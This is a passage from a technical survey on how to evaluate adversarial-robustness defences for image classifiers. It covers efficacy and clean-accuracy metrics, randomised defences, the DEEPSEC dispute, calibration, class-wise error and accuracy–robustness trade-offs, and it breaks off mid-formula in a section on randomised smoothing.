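| ME-Net | 35% | 15% | 10% for its classifier alone |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | over 40% for adversarial training alone |

The designers of Mixup inference had also reported 63.4% accuracy against an attacker unaware of the defence, about 21 percentage points above the base model's accuracy under attack. Against the stronger attack, the defence added 1.4 points. The gap between these gains directly measures how much an uninformed attack can exaggerate a defence's efficacy, though Mixup inference uses a different kind of randomness from the noise in L1 and RPENN.

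The designers' own adaptive attack averaged the finished images from several runs. Each run had already failed, so averaging hardly helped. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the random blending in every step, so that each gradient reflected the whole defended model. For ME-Net they used EOT, averaging 40 gradients per step. They also found that ME-Net with adversarial training was less robust than adversarial training alone, probably because the training used a weak attack and the network learned to resist the wrong examples.

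Randomness may still be useful despite these results. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas and explicitly left open whether better versions of those ideas could help. ME-Net's classifier kept about 10% accuracy even when they attacked it without the random step, which suggests that training on damaged images had made it somewhat more robust. But none of these defences was as robust as its first evaluation suggested.

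### AutoAttack and the re-evaluations of 2025 and 2026

If designers tend to attack their own defences badly, one remedy is to take the choice of attack away from them. Croce and Hein did this with AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines two automatic versions of projected gradient descent with two other attacks, including Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The user has no settings to tune, and an image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard also lists each model's best known accuracy figure, since another attack may do better than AutoAttack.

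Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own. This is compatible with using AutoAttack, which is automated, as a minimum test. AutoAttack reliably catches defences that survived earlier attacks only because those attacks used too few steps or a bad step size. But it isn't designed for any particular new defence, so passing it is weaker evidence than surviving an attack made for that defence. For randomised defences, a version called AutoAttack-rand uses expectation over transformation (EOT).

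*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) is a recent example of careful reporting on such tests. Its randomised CIFAR-10 model correctly labels 86.81% of clean images, and 76.10% after 100 steps of projected gradient descent under an L-infinity limit. The team also ran AutoAttack-rand, Square Attack and transfer attacks, and does not treat the AutoAttack-rand result as a worst case. It presents the steady fall in accuracy with more attack steps as a good sign, because the gradients evidently still guide the attack. That is fair, but by the 2019 guidance, an accuracy that is still falling also means that the attack hasn't finished, so the 76.10% is too high by an unknown amount.

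Diffusion purification adds noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove it, in the hope of also removing the attacker's change. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) provides the strongest recent evidence on noise as a defence. It tested diffusion purification with the same random choices in the attack and the test, and accuracy under attack fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet.

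The paper interprets the lower figures as the model's actual robustness and attributes the rest to the effect of randomness on the attack. However, the test gives the attacker the seeds, which the threat model for L1 and RPENN rules out. An attacker without the seeds can't do better than an equally skilled one who has them, so accuracy with secret seeds should be above the lower figures. The difference depends on how well EOT works, which an evaluator has to measure separately.

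Black-box attackers can average over noise too. The 2019 guidance named randomised models as the most common reason that attacks without gradients fail. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that if Square Attack submits each image several times and averages the outputs, it succeeds almost 80% of the time against one randomised defence on CIFAR-10 and 70% against two others. Submitting each image ten times takes ten times as many queries, so noise slows the attack, but this protects a system only if the system limits queries. The paper proposes a competing defence that did better in the same test, but the designers of that defence ran the test themselves.

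Evaluators can also underestimate a randomised defence. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reports that testing each altered image with a single random run gives very unstable estimates. When saved images from DiffAttack, an earlier attack on purification, were retested, the defended model's accuracy was substantially higher than the attack had originally indicated. A likely reason is that an attack often stops at its first success, which may be luck. If an altered image fools the defence in only 10% of random runs, an attack that checks it after each of 50 steps will record a success more than 99% of the time, though a fresh submission of the same image would succeed only 10% of the time. Retesting is also faster than repeating the attack, taking 27 seconds per image rather than 13 minutes for one defence.

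### Counting an image only if every attack fails

Efficacy can account for an attacker who knows the defence if the adversarial examples are made against h+d instead of h, but the count has to include the images on which the attack fails. Replacing A_h(S) with A_{h+d}(S) would leave those images out, because the sequence contains only successful attacks. If a defence has no randomness, h+d mislabels every successful example against it by definition, so its efficacy would be 0 whether the attack succeeded on one image or on all of them.

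A better measure starts from all the images in S and a stated limit on the size of the change. An evaluator runs a set of attacks on h+d and counts an image as defended only if the model still labels it correctly after every one of them:

E*(d) = (images in S that h+d labels correctly under every attack) / |S|

The set of attacks should include leaving the image unchanged, so that an image h+d mislabels when clean can't count as defended and E* can't exceed quality on the same images. If attacks could change the image without limit, E* would be close to 0 for every defence. On an unfiltered test set, E* is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because adding another attack can't raise E*.

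Efficacy scores for separate attacks don't determine E*, the share of images that survive all of them. Two scores of 0.8 are compatible with any E* from 0.6 to 0.8, and the range widens with more attacks. For the larger of the two RPENN ensembles selected in 2019, Nowotka's tables give efficacies between 0.80 and 0.92 against the five attacks other than L-BFGS. Between about 28% and 80% of the images could therefore have survived all five, and those examples were made against VGG19 rather than the ensemble.

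Counting image by image also makes it easier to compare defences that share a threat model. With a separate score for each attack, one defence may do better against attack A and another against attack B, but a user learns little from this if A is too weak for anyone to choose.

A randomised defence may give the same image different labels, so "labels correctly" needs a further definition. An evaluator can run h+d on each altered image many times with new seeds, estimate the chance of a correct label, and use the lowest chance across attacks for each image. The average of these minimums over all images is the worst-case accuracy for a single submission. It is best to choose the strongest attack on each image with one set of seeds and score it with another. Otherwise the evaluator will sometimes pick an attack that was just lucky and make the defence look worse than it is.

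### Repeated attempts

Measuring efficacy per submission makes sense only if the attacker can submit just once. If a defended model labels an altered image correctly in 85% of independent draws, an attacker who submits the image ten times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.80.

That calculation assumes that every image has the same chance of 0.85. An efficacy of 0.85 is only an average over images, and the same average can come from very different patterns:

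| How the model reaches 0.85 | Attacker succeeds in one try | In ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every image is right in 85% of draws | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Half the images are always right, half in 70% of draws | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 85% of images are always right, 15% always wrong | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The first pattern is the worst for the defender, because any variation between images lowers the attacker's success over ten tries. A large ensemble comes closer to the last pattern, because voting makes its answer to each image nearly the same every time. Two defences with equal efficacy can therefore offer very different protection against a persistent attacker, and an evaluator needs the results for each image to tell them apart.

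Repeated submission can succeed even without an adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues found that one randomised classifier mislabelled unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit a clean image until the classifier got it wrong. If a noise defence had a quality of 0.98 and its errors were spread evenly over all images and draws, 100 submissions of one clean photograph would have an 87% chance of producing at least one wrong label. In practice the errors probably fall mostly on images near a decision boundary, so an attacker would do well to start with those.

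Reusing the same noise on each installation would stop this, but the defended model is then an ordinary network with slightly different weights or inputs, and an attacker who can query it freely may learn enough to attack it directly. Computing the seed from the picture itself doesn't help much, since changing one pixel by one brightness level produces a new seed and so a new draw. A limit on attempts is more reliable where the system can enforce one, as with a face-recognition login. A car can't limit how many times its camera sees an altered road sign. It can take a vote over many frames, which guards against an occasional lucky draw but not against a sign that fools the network in most frames.

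## What accuracy on clean data leaves out

Quality is easier to measure than efficacy because it involves no attacker. But accuracy on clean data is an average over many images, so two defended models with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter to their users. They can get different images wrong, lose accuracy in different classes, or give answers with different levels of confidence. Models that are allowed to refuse to answer can also differ in how often they refuse.

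### Twenty answers lost and twenty gained

Suppose the base model h labels 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly. One defence leaves every answer unchanged. Another makes the model mislabel 20 images that h got right and correctly label 20 that h got wrong. Both defended models are 90% accurate, like h, but the second has changed at least 40 answers. A user who had checked h on the images that mattered most to them, such as stop signs, would have to repeat the check on the second model.

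On the filtered test set of Potdevin and colleagues, which leaves out the 20 gains, the second defence would have a quality of 880/900, or 0.978.

The number of changed answers also determines how precisely a test can compare two models. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't show which is more accurate. If b answers are newly wrong and c are newly right out of N, the difference in accuracy is (c − b)/N, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/N when the difference is small. Here that is √40/1,000, or 0.6 percentage points, so the test can't rule out that the second defence lowers true accuracy by a point. Someone who knew only the two accuracies and treated them as coming from separate samples would calculate 1.3 points. With a randomised defence, some answers change from one run to the next, so an evaluator should also compare two runs of the defended model.

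### DEEPSEC's five utility measures

Ling and colleagues (2019) counted changed answers in *DEEPSEC*, a software platform with 16 attacks and 13 defences, which they tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They separate a defence's "utility", meaning how well it preserves the model's behaviour on clean data, from its "security". Their five utility measures compare h with h+d on the same N clean images:

- Classification accuracy variance is the accuracy of h+d minus the accuracy of h. ("Variance" here just means change.)
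- The classification rectify ratio is c/N, the share of answers that are newly right.
- The classification sacrifice ratio is b/N, the share that are newly wrong.
- Classification confidence variance is the average of |p(y) − p′(y)|, where p(y) and p′(y) are the probabilities that h and h+d give the correct label y.
- Classification output stability is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' full lists of probabilities.

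The first measure equals the second minus the third. In the example above, both ratios are 0.02 and the accuracy variance is 0.

The last two measures use only images that both models label correctly. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between lists p and p′ is ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ p′ ln(p′/m), where m is the average of the two lists and each sum runs over the classes. It is 0 for identical lists and at most 0.69, so a high "stability" score means that the outputs changed a lot. If h gives cat, dog and fox the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and h+d gives them 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the confidence variance is 0 because the correct label, "cat", has the same probability both times, but the divergence is 0.017.

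Ling and colleagues concluded that most of the defences that return a label stopped some attacks, but none stopped all of them. They also concluded that defences that retrain the model were usually more secure than the others.

### The dispute over DEEPSEC

In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (2019), Carlini rejected most of the platform's security results. His main objection, which also applies to the VGG19 experiment, was that DEEPSEC made its adversarial examples against undefended models and then replayed them on the defended ones. In a GitHub discussion titled *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), the DEEPSEC team replied that their paper had stated its assumption that the attacker was unaware of the defence. They added that adaptive attacks depend on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given one is the best. That is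 true, but a stronger attack still gives a better estimate of robustness than a weaker one. Carlini answered that the paper should then limit its conclusions to transferred examples, since a conference speaker had already cited it as evidence that defences work against white-box attacks.

Carlini and the DEEPSEC team also disagreed about using averages. DEEPSEC ranked defences by their mean accuracy over attacks with different threat models, although real attackers don't choose attacks at random. In *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (2019), the team compared this to calling Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, though neither is safe from every attack. Carlini agreed that security is a matter of degree but wanted to compare worst cases. His example was two defences on CIFAR-10 under the same L-infinity limit, one with about 45% accuracy and the other with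 9%.

The team conceded one error in their version of adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD), which mixed clean images into a loss that should have used only adversarial ones. In *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (2019), they promised to fix this but defended their use of the same small network and short training for every defence, because they thought anything else would be unfair. Aleksander Madry, whose group had developed the method, largely sided with Carlini. He accepted that a fixed network could be a fair basis for comparison, but only if the evaluator tuned the defence's other settings to suit it.

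Like the efficacy formula, DEEPSEC counted only examples that had fooled the base model, and Carlini objected that this made its scores for different attacks impossible to compare. A one-step attack fooled the base model on 134 of 1,000 images, and 39% of those also fooled the adversarially trained model. A stronger, iterative version fooled the base model on all 1,000, and 16.3% of those also fooled the adversarially trained model. The iterative attack therefore fooled the adversarially trained model on 163 images and the one-step attack on about 52, even though the one-step attack had the higher percentage.

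Carlini told readers to disregard three tables of security results, except as evidence about transfer. He did not dispute the definitions of the utility measures, which remain useful. However, any utility score for the faulty PGD training describes a different method from correct PGD training. Training partly on clean images probably raised its clean accuracy, while the small network and short training may have lowered it, so the score could be too high or too low. DEEPSEC also gave no error bars. When Carlini ran one of its attacks 16 times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points.

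### Confidence and calibration

DEEPSEC's confidence variance doesn't distinguish a rise in confidence from a fall. It also leaves out images that either the original or the defended model mislabels, where too much confidence does the most harm. Suppose two defended models each label 90% of clean images correctly, but one always assigns a probability of 0.90 to its answer and the other 0.99. If the owner has a person check every answer below 0.95, that person will see all of the first model's mistakes and none of the second's.

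A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator groups answers with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The first model above has an ECE of 0 and the second 0.09. Defensive distillation, which makes softmax return almost exactly 1 for one class, would produce a badly calibrated model even if it left every predicted label unchanged.

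The measured effect of adversarial training on calibration depends on which models researchers compare. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeated an earlier comparison using a few similar networks and confirmed that robust models were better calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0876, against 0.2722 for ordinary models. Across a diverse set of models, however, adversarial training made calibration worse. A designer therefore has to measure the calibration of the particular model.

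### Unequal losses across classes

In the VGG19 experiment, a quality of 0.98 means that the defended model loses about 702 of the 35,104 correct answers. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the filtered test set contains about 35 photographs per class. The losses could be spread over all the classes, or the model could have stopped recognising 20 classes altogether.

Adversarial training has an uneven effect across classes, though noise defences may not. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD adversarial training. The table shows the error rates for the two hardest and two easiest classes. In the last column, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255, which was enough to fool the ordinary network on every image.

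| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Increase in points | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 | 34.3% |

The average clean error after adversarial training was 15.5%, which doesn't show that the model mislabels more than a third of cats. Cats also gained the least protection. The pattern is less clear in relative terms, because the error rates for cats and cars both more than tripled. But a user who cares about the number of mistakes will notice 235 more per 1,000 cats far sooner than 43 more per 1,000 cars.

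CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so a shortage of cat images can't explain the gap between classes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also found gaps between classes on balanced data, and adversarial training widened them. Xu and colleagues call the gaps under ordinary training negligible, although their figures for cats and cars differ by a factor of six.

They explain the widening with a simple model of two equally common classes, one more spread out than the other. In a one-dimensional version, the compact class is normally distributed around −2 with standard deviation 1, and the spread-out class around +2 with standard deviation 2. The single boundary with the lowest average error is at −0.34, where the compact class has an error of 4.8% and the spread-out class 12.1%. Now suppose an attacker can move any point by up to 1. The attacker pushes each class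 towards the other, so the best boundary is the one that would be best for clean data if the centres were at −1 and +1, which is +0.24. On clean data, moving the boundary there lowers the compact class's error to 1.3% and raises the spread-out class's by nearly 7 points, to 18.9%. The average error rises by only 1.6 points, from 8.5% to 10.1%.

The model explains why robust training can favour an easy class, but it also predicts that accuracy on that class will rise on clean data. In the experiment, clean accuracy fell even for ships and cars, so something else must also have reduced it.

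To reduce the gaps between classes, Xu and colleagues propose training with limits on how far any class's error can exceed the average, one limit for clean images and another for images under attack. A buyer could use the same limits as an acceptance test. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports the average accuracy, the accuracy of the worst class, and the standard deviation across classes divided by the average. For test sets with only 50 or 100 images per class, it reports the worst 10% of classes instead of the single worst, which is sensible because the lowest of many noisy scores may be low by chance.

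### Refusing clean inputs

For a defence that can reject inputs, the simplest way to extend quality is to count a rejected clean image as not correct. If f is the false positive rate and a is the accuracy on the clean images that the model accepts, then

quality = (1 − f) × a

Suppose again that h labels 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly. A detector rejects 100 of them, of which h would have got 45 right and 55 wrong. The defended model labels 855 of the remaining 900 correctly, so users receive 45 fewer correct answers than before. Its quality is 0.855, even though its accuracy on accepted images is 95%, five points higher than h's accuracy on all 1,000.

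If accuracy is measured only on accepted inputs, a designer can raise it by rejecting more inputs. A detector that accepted only the easiest image could reach 100%. Metzen's detector would have scored 91.5% by this measure, although only about 66% of all clean images were both accepted and classified correctly.

Counting every refusal as an error can be too harsh, since a refusal often does less harm than a wrong label. In the example, the base model makes 100 errors, while the defended model makes 45 errors and 100 refusals. If a refusal does less than 0.55 times as much harm as an error, the detector reduces total harm even without an attacker. The evaluator doesn't know this ratio for every user, so it is better to report all three shares: 85.5% right, 4.5% wrong and 10% refused.

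These shares must come from one threshold that the defender fixed in advance. In an unfinished draft of his critique, Carlini objected that DEEPSEC had adjusted its detectors' thresholds separately for each attack, although a real defender has to choose before knowing which attack will come. The resulting share of clean images wrongly refused ranged from 1.5% to 9.0%.

### Clean images unlike the test set

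Clean data includes every ordinary input, not only photographs like those in the test set. Pictures may be out of focus or grainy without an attacker's involvement. A noise defence adds its own noise to any already in the picture. Potdevin and colleagues chose a standard deviation of 4.09 brightness levels for L1 to keep quality above 0.98. On photographs with independent camera noise of the same size, the total would be √2 × 4.09, or 5.8 levels. The base model would also lose accuracy on such photographs, so an evaluator needs to test both h and h+d on them.

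CIFAR-10-C, a common test of accuracy on corrupted images, applies 15 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. *Generalist++* (2025) reports 75.20% accuracy at the highest severity for standard adversarial training and 77.76% for one version of its method. These figures compare two defences but don't show whether either does better than an undefended model.

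*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) also tests CIFAR-10.1, a set of newly collected photographs, and measures the relative loss:

Δ = (clean accuracy − accuracy on shifted data) / clean accuracy

Its method had a smaller Δ than full adversarial training on three of five corruption and natural-shift benchmarks. However, a model with a smaller Δ can be less accurate on the shifted images. For example, a model that falls from 80% to 68% has a Δ of 15%, while one that falls from 95% to 76% has a Δ of 20% but is more accurate on the shifted images. Reports of Δ should therefore include the accuracy on both clean and shifted images.

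A network that is robust to small adversarial changes may not be robust to ordinary ones. Adversarial training discourages a network from using patterns that an attacker can easily alter, but *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) points out that these patterns may survive blur or compression. Losing them could reduce accuracy on corrupted images. The choice of corruptions also matters. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, cites an argument that the huge collections of web images used to train some models often already contain images like those in ImageNet-C, the ImageNet counterpart of CIFAR-10-C. For a particular product, a few hundred labelled pictures from its own cameras may be more informative than either benchmark.

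### A fuller report on quality

The most useful addition to a quality score would be a file with one row for each clean test image in each run. Each row would give the true label, the labels and probabilities from h and h+d, and whether h+d abstained. The evaluator already has this data after measuring quality, and readers could use it to calculate any of the measures above.

A short summary should cover the whole test set, including images that h gets wrong. It should give the shares of images classified correctly, classified wrongly and refused, the numbers newly right and newly wrong, the accuracy on the worst classes, and the calibration error. It should also give these figures for data that resembles the intended use. If there is room for only two numbers besides quality, the refusal rate and the worst-class accuracy are probably the best choices, because the average can hide very large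 losses in both.

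## Why higher efficacy tends to lower quality

On VGG19, noise strong enough to undo most attacks also lowered quality. A defence can avoid this conflict on fixed adversarial examples, where even swapping in another network can score well on both measures. It is less clear whether a model can keep its clean accuracy and also resist an attacker who adapts to it. Researchers have mostly studied this question using clean accuracy and robust accuracy, both measured on the whole test set.

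Adversarial training shows the conflict. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained the same network architecture on CIFAR-10 against attackers with different L-infinity limits, and tested each network at the limit it was trained with.

| Attacker's limit per colour value | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.2% | under 1% at a limit of 2/255 |
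| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

When half of the images in each training batch were clean, clean accuracy at the largest limit rose to 84.7%, but robust accuracy fell to 37.6%. Clean and robust accuracy don't always conflict, though. On MNIST with a limit of 0.1, the adversarially trained network was more accurate on clean digits than the ordinary one (99.36% against 99.31%). Adversarial training also improved clean accuracy when there were only a few training images.

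### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, even with unlimited training data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one reliable feature, x₁, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

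When p = 0.95, d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and the label is +1, a single weak feature is positive only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03 and standard deviation 0.01, so it is positive 99.87% of the time. To maximise clean accuracy, a classifier should therefore rely on the average instead of x₁.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can lower each weak feature by that amount. This moves the mean of their average from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier that relies on that average is then right only 0.13% of the time. Flipping the sign of x₁ would take a change of more than 1, so a classifier that uses x₁ alone is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

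The general result is that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ satisfies

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

when the attacker's limit is 2η or more. With p = 0.95, the right-hand side is 19δ.

The proof works because the attack makes the weak features look exactly as if they came from the other class. An attacked input with label +1 and x₁ = +1 is then indistinguishable from a clean input with label −1 whose reliable feature happens to be wrong. If the classifier answers +1, it is right about the attacked input and wrong about the clean one. Let q be the probability that the classifier follows x₁ when x₁ and the weak features disagree, and r the probability that it goes against both when they agree. Then

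clean error = (1 − p)q + p·r

accuracy under this attack = p·q + (1 − p)r

Going against all the evidence is a poor strategy, so the best classifiers have r close to 0. When r is 0, the clean error is 0.05q and the robust accuracy is 0.95q, and the factor of 19 is the ratio of robust accuracy to clean error.

| q | Highest clean accuracy | Highest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
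| 0.2 | 99% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 76% |
| 1 | 95% | 95% |

Clean and robust accuracy do conflict in this task, but giving up only five points of clean accuracy raises robust accuracy from zero to 95%. The CIFAR-10 network lost 12.6 points of clean accuracy and reached only 41.9% robust accuracy. The task may explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, but not why real networks gain so little robustness for the accuracy they lose.

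There is some evidence that real images have weak features of this kind. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate handwritten 5s from 7s, using only the pixels most correlated with the label. These classifiers were robust without adversarial training. Adding less correlated pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

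robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean inputs that the model mislabels. Boundary error is the share of clean inputs that the model labels correctly but that lie close enough to a boundary for the attacker to change the label. A better model could reduce both errors, so these definitions alone don't imply a conflict.

Their toy example shows how a conflict can arise. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between positive and negative in stripes as wide as the attacker's limit. With a limit of 0.1, there are ten stripes. A classifier that knows the stripes has no natural error, but every input is within 0.1 of a stripe with the opposite label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50%. It has no boundary error, because no attack can change its answer, so its robust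 error is also 50%.

Zhang and colleagues' training method, TRADES, lets the developer choose how much weight each kind of error gets. It minimises the average over the training images of

loss(f(x), y) + β · max loss(f(x), f(x′))

where f(x) is the network's output, y is the true label, and the maximum is over all altered images x′ within the limit. (The paper writes 1/λ for β.) The term on the left is small when the network labels clean images correctly. The term with β is small when the network gives nearly the same output for an image and its worst alteration, whether or not that output is right. A network that returned the same answer for every picture would make it as small as possible. This is why a large β costs clean accuracy: in the striped example, it pushes the network towards always answering "positive".

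In each training step, the developer adds tiny random noise to an image and then uses projected gradient descent to find an alteration that changes the output as much as possible. The noise is necessary because the two outputs are identical at the original image, so the gradient there is zero. The developer then adjusts the weights to reduce the whole sum. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.031, or about 8/255. Robust accuracy is 100% minus both errors.

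| β | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 10.4% | 51.9% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 16.2% | 34.2% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 50.6% |

As β increases, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a steadily larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points and raises robust accuracy by 11.2. Raising it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robust accuracy by only 1.0. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by just 0.25 points and raises robust accuracy by 4.6.

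Which β looks best also depends on the attack. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy was 88.6% with β = 1 and 84.9% with β = 6. The network with β = 6 was more accurate under 20 steps of projected gradient descent (56.6% against 49.1%), but less accurate under the Carlini–Wagner attack (81.2% against 84.0%). The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises L2 distance, so it probably found few adversarial examples within the L-infinity limit, and the scores mostly reflect clean accuracy. An evaluator who ran only this attack would conclude that the larger β had reduced both clean accuracy and robustness.

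### Are real image classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the conflict is not inherent in real image data, because images from different classes are too far apart for an attacker to move an image from one class into another. To test this, they measured the smallest L-infinity distance between any two training images with different labels. If that distance is more than twice the attacker's limit, an altered image is always closer to its original class than to any other.

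| Data set | Attacker's limit | Smallest distance between classes | Distance ÷ twice the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 images because they were either very noisy or duplicates with conflicting labels. Yang and colleagues excluded a few similar images from Restricted ImageNet.

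"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" proves that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is right on every clean input and resists every change up to r. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. For example, a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat is at distance 0 from the class of cats and at least 0.212 from every other class. After an attacker changes it by 0.031, it is at most 0.031 from the cats and at least 0.181 from every other class, so the label stays the same.

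Building this classifier, however, would require knowing every possible image in each class. With only the training images, a new photograph of a cat could easily be nearer to a training image of a dog than to any of a cat. The proof would also work for arbitrary labels on any set of well-spaced images, so it shows that a suitable function exists, but not that a network could learn it.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured data sets and not the underlying distributions. They argue that close pairs from different classes must at least be rare, since none appear in the test sets. But a sample from the artificial task with one reliable feature would also contain no close pairs. With 10,000 weak features, even the closest two inputs from different classes in a sample of 50,000 would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the attacker needs to change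 each feature by only 0.06. The bound on robust accuracy still holds, because it depends on the small gap between class averages and not on the distance between individual inputs. Large distances between sampled images therefore don't show that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on new ones.

Their experiments with trained networks are better evidence. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 99.8% of clean training images and 93.5% of attacked ones, compared with 83.5% of clean test images and 43.5% of attacked ones. The network was evidently large enough to be accurate and robust on its training images, but most of its robustness did not carry over to new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses the amount of training data.

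If poor generalisation is part of the problem, standard remedies for it should improve both measures. Yang and colleagues tried dropout. For TRADES on SVHN with β = 3, it raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. For TRADES on CIFAR-10 with β = 6, it raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and hardly changed clean accuracy. But for ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points. The robust accuracies were measured with a ten-step attack, so the true values are probably lower.

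### Does the altered image keep its label?

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) disputes another premise of the artificial task, that the attacker's inputs are proper adversarial examples. Bayes' rule gives this objection some support. Suppose the attacker takes a typical input with label +1 and x₁ = +1 and moves the average of its weak features to −0.03. The reliable feature favours +1 by odds of 19 to 1, but the weak features favour −1 by about 66 million to 1. By the rules of the task, an input like this almost certainly has the label −1, yet a model that predicts −1 is marked wrong. The striped example has the same problem, since an input moved into the next stripe has a new true label.

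For photographs, however, the true label is usually what a person sees. A picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat if the attacker alters only patterns that people ignore, even if those patterns were strong statistical evidence for "cat". Tsipras and colleagues suggest that networks may beat people on some benchmarks because they use such patterns. If so, a network that has to ignore them will lose some accuracy.

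Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute part of the conflict to the usual objective of adversarial training. This objective compares the true probabilities for the original image x with the network's probabilities for the altered image x′, and is lowest when the network's probabilities stay the same throughout the neighbourhood of x. Pang and colleagues deny that a good model should behave this way.

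Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 for x and 0.6 for a blurrier x′. A perfect model would output 0.9 and 0.6. The usual objective compares the model's output for x′ with the true probabilities for x, so the perfect model has an error of 0.23, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A model that wrongly output 0.9 for both would have an error of zero. The self-consistent robust error (SCORE) instead compares the output for x′ with the true probabilities for x′, so the perfect model's error is zero.

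SCORE removes this conflict from the training objective, but it could still appear in test scores. For test scores, Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely true label is the same everywhere within the attacker's limit. A model that output the true probabilities would then be as accurate and as robust as any model could be. This assumption excludes the artificial task, where the most likely label changes within the limit. The two sides disagree about whether the assumption holds for photographs.

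Nobody knows the true probabilities for real altered images, so Pang and colleagues could not minimise SCORE directly. They derived upper bounds on versions of it, and these led them to replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence in existing methods with the squared difference between probabilities. For TRADES on a small CIFAR-10 network, this raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.5%, while robust accuracy stayed at about 49%. The choice of loss function had therefore caused some of the earlier drop in clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues expect clean and robust accuracy to remain in conflict in practice wherever training data is limited.

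### Noise with a guarantee

None of these training methods proves that a particular image is safe. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to get such a proof by adding random noise. In randomised smoothing, a base classifier f labels many copies of an image, each with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

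Suppose f gives the top label with probability at least p_A, and every other label with probability at most p_B. Then no change with an L2 size below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

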